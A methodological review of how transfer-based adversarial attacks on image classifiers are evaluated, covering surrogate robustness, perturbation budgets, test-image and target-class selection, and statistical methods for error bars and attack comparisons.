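Recent studies seem to disagree about whether robust surrogates produce stronger attacks on standard targets. Awad and colleagues found that they do, with attacks from robust surrogates leaving standard targets with 26.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 32.9% for attacks from standard surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite with their nine attacks. On ImageNet, attacks from undefended surrogates cut the accuracy of undefended targets by 33 percentage points on average, while attacks from three defended surrogates cut it by only 5 to 8.

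The perturbation budget probably explains much of this. Awad and colleagues allowed pixel values to change by up to 16/255, and Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4/255. A robust surrogate is trained to resist small changes, so an attack with a small budget may not fool even the surrogate itself. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette results are a more direct check, because they attacked the same kinds of surrogate with several budgets. Against VGG16, mildly robust surrogates beat standard ones by 3.5 points at 4/255, 23 points at 8/255 and 35 points at 16/255. The strength of the adversarial training also differs between studies, and Jiang and Chen's sweep shows how much that can matter.

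With a large budget, the choice of surrogate alone can make a basic attack look strong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks at the common budget of 16/255. Plain PGD fooled three standard classifiers on 6% of images when the surrogate was a standard ResNet-50, and on 78% when it was a robust Swin-B. The best of the seven attacks they tried on the ResNet-50, OPS, reached 72%. One of the three targets is also a Swin-B, and without it PGD on the robust surrogate drops to 70% and OPS on the ResNet-50 rises to 74%. PGD then no longer beats OPS, but it still does far better than it did on the ResNet-50.

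They argue that this test is too permissive, because a large perturbation may damage the content of the image instead of exploiting a weakness the models share. Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, since PGD on the standard ResNet-50 had the same budget and mostly failed. But a robust surrogate may direct the changes at shapes that every classifier needs. They recommend a budget of 4/255, at which the success rate from the standard ResNet-50 falls to 14% for OPS and 3% for PGD. When both surrogate and target are robust, OPS and PGD succeed about equally often at this budget, at 5.9% and 5.8%.

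### Does a surrogate's robustness predict transfer?

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defended surrogate's robustness does not significantly affect how well attacks transfer to defended targets. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, divided the ranking into ten equal parts and drew one model at random from each. They then used each of the ten as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

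Ten surrogates are too few to support this conclusion. With ten points, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.86, by the usual approximation, and a correlation of zero has an interval of about −0.63 to 0.63. The ten models also differ in architecture and training method, which could hide a moderate effect of robustness.

A correlation coefficient can also miss a nonlinear relationship. In Jiang and Chen's sweep, the correlation between training budget and success rate is −0.46, within the range that Fenaux and colleagues take as evidence of no link, yet the success rate changes by 47 points. The two experiments use different targets and measures of robustness, so this shows only that Fenaux and colleagues' test could have missed such a relationship, not that it did.

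Their results do show that it matters whether the surrogate is defended at all. Attacks lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 targets by an average of 2.5 points when the surrogate was undefended, and by 7 to 9 points when it was defended.

### One trick, two opposite effects

Jiang and Chen found that the Diverse Inputs Method, the random resizing and padding that many attacks now include by default, can help or hurt an attack depending on the surrogate. In their main experiment, they added it to MI-FGSM and used 1,000 ImageNet images, four targets and a budget of 16/255. It raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with a standard ResNet-50 as surrogate, but lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust ResNet-50.

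Neither the seed nor the sample of images can explain this. Across five seeds, which changed only the random resizing, the averages had standard deviations of 0.5 points for the standard surrogate and 0.3 points for the robust one. Jiang and Chen also resampled the images, and the sign of the effect did not change for either surrogate on any of the four targets.

They suggest that averaging gradients over resized copies of an image removes noise but also shifts the result away from the original image's gradient. Standard models have noisy gradients, so the benefit of removing noise would outweigh the harm from the shift. To measure the noise, they compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at slightly altered copies. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one, which therefore has little noise to remove. They offer this only as a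 candidate explanation, partly because their simplified mathematical model describes the real gradients poorly.

The effect is smaller on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it stays within 1.5 points of zero. It also varies among robust surrogates. In a test of nine on CIFAR-10, resizing lowered results by 4 to 10 points, and Jiang and Chen could not explain the differences.

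The choice of attack library can matter nearly as much as the surrogate. In one study, MI-FGSM attacks from the same robust surrogate to Swin-B succeeded on 68.6% of images with one library and 42.2% with another, because the libraries differ in default step count, step size and image processing. So when two papers report different success rates for two surrogates, the difference may come from the software rather than the surrogates.

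### Rankings that reverse

Papers usually show that a new attack beats older ones on a few surrogates. If the surrogate changes how well each attack works, that ranking may not hold on other surrogates. This can happen even when the surrogates differ only in when their training stopped. Miller and Vosoughi tested ILA, a method that refines a finished adversarial image by strengthening its effect on one of the surrogate's inner layers. On a fully trained surrogate, adding ILA to the simple attack cut a ResNet18 target's accuracy from 22.4% to 10.0%. On the undertrained surrogate, the target's accuracy was 2.2% with the simple attack alone and 2.4% with ILA added.

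Fenaux and colleagues' results include a larger reversal. For four of their nine attacks, the table shows how many points of accuracy defended CIFAR-10 targets lost with each surrogate.

| Attack | Undefended surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Median defended surrogate | Most robust defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.6 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.4 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 |
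| LGV | 3.1 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| AutoAttack | 1.6 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

OPS ranks first of nine attacks with undefended surrogates but fifth with the median defended surrogate, where VNI-FGSM ranks first. This comparison is not fully controlled, because for the undefended results Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates named in each attack's original paper where they could, so some attacks may have had better surrogates than others.

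LGV and AutoAttack give a cleaner example, because both attacks used the same surrogate within each defended column. LGV is ahead by 2.4 points with the least robust surrogate and behind by 6.4 points with the median one. Both surrogates are defended CIFAR-10 models, and a paper that used only one of them could have reported either attack as stronger, depending on which it used.

LGV's extra training may explain the reversal. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, without adversarial examples, and attacks the resulting networks. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes some of the surrogate's robustness. If so, LGV would lose the advantage that a robust surrogate gives against defended targets, but do better against undefended ones. With the median defended surrogate, LGV lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 86 points, while none of the other eight attacks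 lowered it by more than 24.

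## How much do the chosen test images and target classes matter?

Attacking every image in a large dataset takes a long time, so most researchers use a sample. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) surveyed studies that attack images from ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set and found that 1,000 was the most common sample size. Researchers often draw the sample at random from the images their models label correctly.

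### Ten thousand draws of 1,000 images

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much the success rate depends on which test images are drawn. They used seven ImageNet classifiers, of which five were CNNs (including ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet) and two were transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). They kept only the images that all seven classified correctly, which left 19,025, or 38% of the validation set. They attacked each image with PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, using each model in turn as the surrogate against the other six.

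Their rules favoured the attacker. The perturbation budget was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. Each attack pushed the image toward a random wrong class and could try up to five classes, but any wrong label from the target model counted as a success. They also checked the target models after every step, which a real transfer attacker cannot do. The success rates are therefore higher than such an attacker could expect.

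Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, computed the success rate from the recorded outcomes, and repeated this 10,000 times. For PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, the rate averaged 44.7% and ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. They report this 12.5-point range as the largest they found, although their detailed results include a 13.6-point range for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet. They warn that random sampling alone could lead two studies to conflicting results.

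### The typical error is much smaller

The gap between the luckiest and unluckiest draw grows with the number of draws, so it says little about the error of a single one. A textbook formula, which Ozbulak and colleagues do not apply, gives the typical error. If an attack succeeds on a share p of a large pool of images, its success rate on N randomly drawn images has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / N ).

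If the success rate is 30% or 70%, its standard deviation across random draws of 1,000 images is 1.4 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 such draws typically lie 7.7 standard deviations apart, or about 11 points. At a success rate of 44.7%, the expected range is about 12 points, close to the published range of 12.5.

The next table extends this comparison to the seven surrogate-target pairs for which Ozbulak and colleagues published full results. The last column is calculated from their average success rates and allows for the pool's limited size.

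| Attack | Average published range | Average range expected from random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10.9 points | 9.0 points |
| MI-FGSM | 7.6 points | 8.4 points |

The fit is rough, but ordinary sampling error accounts for most of the ranges. This error doesn't depend on how much the images differ in difficulty. If half of the images always transfer and half never do, the success rate varies across random draws exactly as much as if every image had a 50% chance of transferring.

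The typical error depends mainly on the number of images. These figures are for a success rate of 30% or 70%:

| Number of images | Standard deviation | Range that contains 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | ± 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ± 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ± 0.9 points |

With 1,000 images, the error from the choice of images is about as large as the effect of retraining networks with new seeds, which was 1.1 to 1.7 points for PGD on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. A study that varies both the images and the seeds has to combine the two errors. If two studies test the same attack on the same models but draw their 1,000 images separately, their results will differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

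### Why a benchmark found stable results

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict Ozbulak and colleagues in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks. They ran the attacks on five random sets of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, each with one image per class. The success rates had small standard deviations across the sets, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that one such set is enough to show how well an attack performs.

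Both findings are compatible with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of five draws would typically be about 3 points apart, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws about 11 points apart. Zheng and colleagues also show that the standard deviation for 1,000 images cannot exceed 1.6 points, even though results on single images from the same class vary widely.

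Their design reduces the spread further. Because each set has one image per class, no set can contain too many images from the easy classes. They also normally report a transfer attack's success rate as an average over all target models (17 for ImageNet), which reduces some of the chance variation on each image.

Whether 1,000 images are enough depends on the size of the difference a study needs to detect. An error of 1.4 points hardly matters when two surrogates differ by 20 points. But Zheng and colleagues also combined attacks in pairs, and the two best pairs succeeded 78.5% and 77.1% of the time. If these rates had come from separately drawn images and a single target, chance could easily explain the 1.4-point gap. Averaging over targets and testing both pairs on the same images make the comparison more precise, but the two percentages alone don't show by how much.

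### Fragile images

A biased choice of images can shift the result much further than an unlucky random draw. Ozbulak and colleagues showed this by finding images whose predicted label changes even without an attack. They added two kinds of random noise to each image and, separately, brightened or darkened all its pixels by the same amount, always within the 38-level budget. For 9,615 images, about half of the total, the prediction of at least one of the seven models changed. Adversarial examples made from these images, which they call fragile, transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410.

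This definition is broad because each image had to survive several rounds of fresh noise on all seven models, so a single failure on the weakest model made it fragile. The attack results are less lopsided. Averaged over the three attacks, 1,743 images transferred in more than 25 of the 42 surrogate-target pairs, and 585 transferred in fewer than five.

A model's confidence on a clean image helps predict whether the image will transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest softmax probability for each clean image by the highest. An image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 has a ratio of 0.8, indicating low confidence, while 0.98 and 0.01 give about 0.01. The correlation between this ratio and the number of pairs in which an image transferred was 0.58 for PGD and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. These correlations are moderate, but images with the highest and lowest ratios differ greatly, as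 these average PGD success rates show.

| Surrogate and target | Tenth of images with the lowest ratios | All images | Tenth with the highest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

A study can introduce such a bias unintentionally. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that every model labeled correctly, which removed images that are hard to classify. Adding one weak classifier to the study would remove more of these images and could change the measured success rate on all the other target models.

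An image's difficulty also depends on the surrogate. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* compared 48 models on 100 images and found that the surrogate that was most often the best was still beaten by another on about 40% of the images. Different attacks, however, tended to struggle with the same combinations of image, surrogate and target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, one attack had an average success rate of 7.2% per surrogate, but 91.9% when an image counted as a success if the adversarial example from any surrogate fooled the target. Few of those images were therefore hard for every surrogate, although an attacker would need feedback from the target to exploit this fully. A list of fragile images made with seven models may not suit a study that uses others.

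### Filtering out the extremes

Ozbulak and colleagues propose removing the images with the highest and lowest probability ratios to make benchmarks more stable. Removing a quarter from each end left 9,511 images. For PGD attacks transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, this reduced the range over 10,000 draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points.

The filter seems unlikely to have caused this reduction. The spread across random draws depends on the average success rate, the number of images drawn and, slightly, the size of the pool. The filter lowered the average only from 44.7% to 42.0%, so by the formula, the range should have fallen from 11.8 to about 11.4 points. About a hundred draws would typically give a range of 7.6 points, but Ozbulak and colleagues state that they made 10,000, as before. Until someone repeats the experiment, the published reduction is weak evidence that the filter makes results more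 stable.

The filter also changes what the experiment measures. The success rate covers only images on which the classifier is neither very sure nor nearly undecided, while a real target receives all kinds. For PGD from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, filtering lowered the average success rate from 27.7% to 22.9%. This 4.8-point shift is more than three times the typical sampling error for 1,000 images, and unlike sampling error, it doesn't shrink with more images. Studies that filter with different models or cut-offs would also test different sets of images.

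### Target classes

Targeted attacks also require a choice of target class. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tested how much this choice matters for an attack whose only surrogate is CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. The attack computes one perturbation per target class and adds it to every image, with a budget of 32/255. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-100 for five target classes. The averages cover seven families of target models, two of which are also shown separately.

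| Target class | Average over seven families | ResNet targets | ViT targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 93.6% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Tiger | 89.1% | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 86.5% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Cup | 78.7% | 65.3% | 97.9% |
| Road | 40.5% | 14.6% | 93.1% |

On ImageNet, the averages ranged from 23.0% for "Labrador retriever" to 69.7% for "hen". On CIFAR-10, they ranged only from 90% to 98%, perhaps because rates so close to 100% have little room to vary. Xu and colleagues report no error bars for these results, so some of the differences could come from chance in computing each perturbation.

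The average for "road" describes none of the targets well. The five CNN families labelled 15% to 27% of the images "road", and the two transformer families labelled about 90% that way. With more transformers among the targets, "road" would have looked like an easy class. Xu and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognize some classes by features, such as colour, that a perturbation cannot easily imitate. If so, this must apply mainly to the CNNs, because the same perturbation worked on the transformers.

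The five CIFAR-100 averages have a standard deviation of 21 points. If we treat the five classes as a random sample of the hundred, their mean of 78% has a standard error of about 10 points as an estimate for all classes. Testing more target classes would reduce this error, but testing more images would not.

Xu and colleagues used class 8 as the target in every dataset for their main results, which suggests that they did not pick it for its success rate. But on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was the easiest of the five classes they tested. With class 8 ("hen") as the target on ImageNet, their attack succeeded 69.7% of the time and the best older attack 66.9%. This 2.8-point lead is small compared with the effect of the target class on their own attack, and it doesn't show which attack would succeed more often with "Labrador retriever" as the target.

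Many targeted experiments instead give each image its own target class. If the classes are drawn at random, easy and hard ones largely average out over 1,000 images, and the formula for sampling error covers the choice of both class and image. With few images, the particular classes drawn matter more. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports that transfer results fluctuated considerably with random target classes, and explains that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an aeroplane.

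Choosing the target class by its rank in the model's output instead removes this randomness but makes the result depend on the rank. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared several rules on 100 images, using an attack that adjusts its images after querying the target model. The attack needed an average of 1.02 queries when the target class was the one the model ranked second, and it succeeded on every image. With the least likely class, it needed 2.20 queries and succeeded on 97% of images. It needed 1.64 queries with the classes assigned in a widely used set of 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition. A pure transfer attack cannot use queries to correct its failures, so the rule would probably affect its success rate more.

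The class of the clean source image also matters, and its effect depends on the target class. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?* (2021), a study of attacks between models that share no labels, reported targeted success rates for each source class, averaged over six target models. The rates varied widely between source classes, but the classes that worked best for producing the label "snake" were not consistently the best for producing "beetle". Researchers therefore cannot correct for an unusual mix of source images by using one ranking of source classes for every target class.

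## How should the variance be measured?

The error bar on a success rate should fit the claim being made. To choose it, a researcher can ask what would change if someone else repeated the experiment. If they downloaded the same surrogate and images, only the attack's random numbers would change. Training their own surrogate and collecting their own images would add more variation, so their result would probably be further from the original.

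Suppose one run of an attack fools a target on 50% of 1,000 images. The standard deviation of this rate is 3 points across retrained surrogates, 1.5 points across new draws of 1,000 images, and 0.3 points across attack seeds. These numbers are invented, but real experiments have produced values of each size. If the three effects are independent, their variances add, and the same 50% has three different standard errors.

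| Claim | What a repetition redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| This surrogate fools the target on half of these images | Attack seed | 0.3 points |
| This surrogate fools the target on half of all such images | Attack seed, images | 1.5 points |
| An attacker who trains such a surrogate can expect a rate of 50% | Attack seed, images, surrogate | 3.4 points |

The last value is √(3² + 1.5² + 0.3²). A paper that makes the third claim but reports the second error bar understates the uncertainty by more than half.

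All three claims treat the target as fixed, which is right if they concern one particular classifier. If the owner might retrain the target, each repetition should also use a new training seed for it. Architectures are harder to handle because researchers choose them by hand, and it is unclear what population they represent. Reporting each architecture separately is usually safer than treating four or five as a random sample.

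### A crossed design

A researcher can measure these components with a crossed design, in which every surrogate attacks every image with several attack seeds and every target classifies every resulting image. With 5 surrogates, 4 targets, 1,000 images and 2 attack seeds per surrogate, this gives 10,000 adversarial images and 40,000 success-or-failure outcomes.

The analysis comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores and ratings. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied it to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error. The experiment trained two types of agent with 30 seeds each and tested every agent on the same set of maps, several times per map. If we replace the maps with images and the repeated tests with attack seeds, and add targets, the variance of the average success rate is

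V_S/n_S + V_T/n_T + V_I/n_I + V_A/n_A + V_ST/(n_S·n_T) + V_SI/(n_S·n_I) + V_TI/(n_T·n_I) + V_R/N.

S, T, I and A stand for surrogates, targets, images and attack seeds. Each V is a variance component, and each n is the number of draws from that source. V_R is the remaining noise in single outcomes, and N is the number of outcomes. The formula leaves out the smaller interactions, which follow the same pattern.

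The terms with two-letter subscripts are interactions. V_SI is large if many images transfer well from one surrogate and badly from another. V_ST is large if some pairs of networks share unusually many weaknesses, and V_TI is large if the targets differ in which images fool them. Adding either surrogates or images shrinks V_SI/(n_S·n_I), but adding images does not change V_S/n_S. If the claim concerns a single fixed target, V_T drops out and V_ST becomes part of the surrogate component.

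The researcher estimates the components by subtraction, because the success rates of several surrogates differ partly because some surrogates are better and partly because single outcomes are noisy. In Ravikumar and colleagues' counts of successful images for ResNet18, the standard deviation is 104 images, of which independent outcomes could explain 29. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(104² − 29²), or about 100 images, due to differences between the networks. When a component is small, this subtraction can give a negative variance, which Reveron-Fonseca reports as zero. Separating V_SI from the attack's own noise requires at least two attack seeds for each surrogate and image.

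The variance components also depend on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca compared an agent's final success rate with a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had learned the task. Random variation in the tests caused 76% of the variance in the verdict. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two types of agent would take about ten seeds per type with the success rate, but about a hundred with the verdict. Recording only whether an attack passes a threshold, such as a 90% success rate, may lose information in the same way.

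### Varying one source at a time

A simpler method is to vary one source of variance while holding the others constant. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did this for five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, labelling the pixels of photographs, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune molecules. They used 200 seeds for each source of randomness in training.

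Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training images. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times with each of several search methods. On average, this caused as much variance as the initial weights did, but few papers repeat the search.

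These results concern models' ordinary performance, and the ranking may differ for attacks. In the experiments on small images described earlier, retraining the networks changed PGD's success rate about as much as drawing another 1,000 images would. Bouthillier and colleagues also redrew the training and test data together, so their data component covers more than the choice of test images.

They warn that the variances from separate sources do not simply add up to the total, partly because the sources interact. The variance from retraining the surrogate with the images held fixed includes the surrogate–image interaction. So does the variance from redrawing the images with the surrogate held fixed, so adding the two counts the interaction twice. A crossed design avoids this by estimating the interaction separately.

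### More surrogates or more images?

The formula shows which extra work would reduce the error most. The next table applies it to the invented components from the start of this section, with a fixed target.

| Surrogates | Images | Attack seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 3.05 points |
| 5 | The same 1,000 for each surrogate | 1 per surrogate | 2.0 points |
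| 5 | A new 1,000 for each surrogate | 1 per surrogate | 1.5 points |
| 20 | The same 1,000 for each surrogate | 1 per surrogate | 1.6 points |
| 20 | A new 1,000 for each surrogate | 1 per surrogate | 0.8 points |

Using ten times as many images barely reduces the standard error, because the surrogate alone contributes 3 points. Using five surrogates reduces it much more and requires half as many adversarial images as the tenfold increase, but it means training four more networks. With the same 1,000 images for each surrogate, the standard error is √(3²/5 + 1.5² + 0.3²/5), or 2.0 points, and it would not fall below 1.5 points however many surrogates were used.

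This calculation assumes that the same images are hard for every surrogate. If half of the image variance came from surrogate–image interaction, averaging over five surrogates would reduce that half too, and the standard error would be 1.8 points.

Extra attack seeds are nearly useless here because the runs have too much in common. Bouthillier and colleagues express this with a formula for the variance of an average over k runs:

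V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V,

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρ · V. In the example, runs that share the surrogate and the images have a correlation of 0.99, so even a hundred attack seeds would leave the standard error at 3.4 points.

A researcher should therefore redraw as many sources of variation as possible in every run, which is the main practical advice of Bouthillier and colleagues. Fixing a source makes the runs agree more closely, but they all share the error from that one draw, and averaging them doesn't remove it. In the table, drawing new images for each of the five surrogates lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.5 points with the same number of attacks.

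Bouthillier and colleagues compared methods of repeating runs by the precision of their averages over up to 100 runs. The ideal method repeated the search for training settings before every run and took 1,070 hours for 100 runs. Searching once and then redrawing everything else took 21 hours, which is 51 times faster. Its average was as precise as one from 100 ideal runs in the best case, but only as precise as one from two ideal runs in the worst case. Two ideal runs would also take about 21 hours, so the saving can disappear when the training settings matter a lot. When they redrew only the initial weights, as most papers do, the average never became more precise than one from two ideal runs.

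Whether runs share images or use new ones also affects how to interpret the spread between them. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows this for a measure of how well a detector separates two kinds of input, and the same reasoning applies to success rates. If each surrogate attacks its own random set of images, the spread between runs already includes the image error. In the example, the five results would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and dividing by √5 gives the correct standard error of 1.5 points.

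If all five surrogates attack the same 1,000 images, their results have a standard deviation of only about 3.0 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.3. This is correct for a claim about those images but too small for a claim about images in general, for which the true standard error is 2.0. The spread between runs does not include the variation from the choice of images, because an unusually easy set raises all five results together.

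If each surrogate gets new images, the researcher can't tell whether a surrogate did well because of its weights or its images. A small crossed experiment can first measure the variance components, and a larger one that redraws everything can then estimate the average.

### Why three seeds do not triple the number of images

A researcher who attacks 1,000 images with three seeds has 3,000 outcomes, but they are not independent. An image that transfers with one seed will probably transfer with the next, so the second outcome adds little information, or none if the attack is plain PGD from the clean image. Treating the outcomes as independent would therefore make the standard error too small. At a success rate of 50%, it would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 0.9 points.

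The more strongly outcomes on the same image are correlated, the less information each one adds. With m outcomes per image and a correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of outcomes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent outcomes. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in information that AI models store for themselves, uses this correction for runs of five models that shared the same seeds. The correlation was 0.69, so its 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones.

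Katzir and Elovici's experiments allow a similar estimate for attacks. On CIFAR-10, the target's seed accounted for about 12% of the variance in outcomes, which implies a correlation of 0.88 between two retrained targets on the same adversarial example. Testing 1,000 adversarial examples on three targets would therefore give about as much information as 1,090 independent outcomes. On MNIST, where the correlation was 0.44, the equivalent number would be about 1,600.

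The correction covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images. If the surrogate is retrained with each of the three seeds, the experiment still has only three surrogates, however many images it uses.

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle this carefully in *ARMOR++*. Their attack uses language models to choose and mix five kinds of perturbation to fool deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or AI-made. They ran every attack with three seeds and counted an image as a success if at least two of the three runs fooled the target. ARMOR++ succeeded on 316 of 713 images, or 44.3%, with a 95% interval from 40.7% to 48.0%. Treating the runs as 2,139 independent trials would have narrowed the interval to about 42.2% to 46.4%.

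They report the variation between seeds separately, as a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, so readers can see that the attack's own randomness matters less than the number of images. Neither figure covers retraining, because all three runs used the same surrogates and targets.

However, the majority vote lowers success rates that are under 50% and raises those that are over 50%. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on every image in every run, the average success rate is 10%, but the attack would succeed in at least two of three runs on only 2.8% of images. Using each image's share of successful runs (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1) would keep the average correct. The researcher can then calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of images.

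### Choosing an interval

The right tool depends on what a repetition would redraw.

| Tool | What it treats as redrawn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval | Images | Retraining |
| t interval over runs | Whatever changed between the runs | Whatever the runs shared |
| Bootstrap over models and images | Models and images | Any source it does not resample |
| Jackknife over models | Models | Images |
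| McNemar's test | Images, when comparing two attacks | Retraining |

A Wilson interval is for a single proportion, such as 316 successes on 713 images. The more familiar formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly near 0% and 100%. One of the older attacks that Korgialas and colleagues tested fooled a surrogate on none of the 713 images. The familiar formula would give 0% plus or minus nothing, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.5%. With rate p, n images and z = 1.96, its two ends are

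( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

A t interval is the natural choice for several retrained surrogates, with each surrogate's success rate treated as a single observation. It is wider than the usual normal interval because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The five runs in the earlier example had a mean of 50% and a standard error of 1.6 points. The multiplier for five runs is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from 45.4% to 54.6%. To compare two attacks that each have their own surrogates, Knopov and Shvai use Welch's t-test, which allows the attacks to have different spreads.

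The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement. Its simplest version resamples single outcomes, which fails for a table of surrogates and images because outcomes in the same row or column are related. In the running example, with five surrogates and the same 1,000 images, it would give a standard error of about 0.7 points instead of 2.0.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples the rows and columns of a table separately, which here means the surrogates and the images. Owen studied the method for tables of customers' film ratings. If a sample includes one surrogate twice and one image three times, their shared outcome counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this counting with people and test words. The researcher calculates the average success rate in each of many such samples and uses the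 spread of these averages as the standard error. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two sources, so the researcher can resample targets too.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for such tables. Owen shows that resampling rows and columns usually overstates the variance a little in large tables, mainly because it counts the noise in single outcomes about three times. But resampling only five surrogates understates the variance between them by a fifth on average, so a t interval is safer when there are few surrogates.

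### Leaving out one model at a time

Experiments that test many networks against each other need a different approach because the pairs are not independent. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* used each of 60 detectors as a surrogate against the other 59, which gives 3,540 pairs. Each detector appears in 118 of them, and one that is an easy target raises the success rate in the 59 pairs where it is the target.

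The study therefore uses a jackknife. It removes one detector, together with all of its pairs, recalculates the result, and repeats this for every detector. If d₍₋g₎ is the result without detector g, d̄ is the average of these results, and G is the number of detectors, the standard error is

√( ((G − 1)/G) · Σ (d₍₋g₎ − d̄)² ).

An ordinary variance has 1/(G − 1) in front of the sum. The jackknife uses a much larger factor because removing one of the 60 detectors hardly changes the result.

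The main results are differences between matched groups of surrogate-target pairs. With AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, success rates were 22.3 points higher (interval 18.9 to 25.8) when surrogate and target had the same architecture. With a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to survive small rotations and shifts, success rates were 13.5 points higher when they shared an architecture and 21.3 points higher when they shared the same pretraining.

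The jackknife does not capture every source of variation. All the detectors came from six architectures, so removing one detector leaves nine others with the same architecture. The study therefore also removed each architecture entirely, and the main findings held. It trained each detector only once, with the same seed, so it could not measure how much retraining would change the results. It also used the same 2,000 images throughout, so the jackknife does not include variation from the choice of images.

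Ravikumar and colleagues' 90 pairs of ResNet18 networks came from only ten networks, so dividing the standard deviation of 1.14 points by √90, which gives 0.12 points, can understate the standard error. If the whole spread came from independent differences in how good the networks were as surrogates and how easy they were as targets, the standard error would be 1.14/√10, or about 0.36 points.

### Comparing two attacks

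Two attacks are easiest to compare on the same surrogates, targets and images. A set of easy images then raises both success rates, and most of this shared effect cancels out in the difference between them. For the same reason, when each run retrains the surrogate with a new seed, both attacks should use that retrained surrogate.

McNemar's test compares two attacks on the same images and models, using only the images on which their outcomes differ. Korgialas and colleagues compared ARMOR++ with its predecessor, ARMOR, on the same 713 images. ARMOR++ alone succeeded on 74 images, and ARMOR alone on 40. If the attacks were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of these 114 images. A split at least as uneven as 74 to 40 would then occur about two times in a thousand (p = 0.0019).

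The 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap (36.1–43.2% for ARMOR and 40.7–48.0% for ARMOR++). If the attacks had been tested on separate images, the 4.7-point difference would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and chance could explain it. Because both were tested on the same images, the standard error is 1.5 points. Overlapping intervals therefore do not show that two attacks are equally good. But the small p-value applies only to these detectors, and retraining them could reverse the order.

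Papers often compare a new attack with a dozen older ones, which makes a false positive more likely. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one is 62%. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

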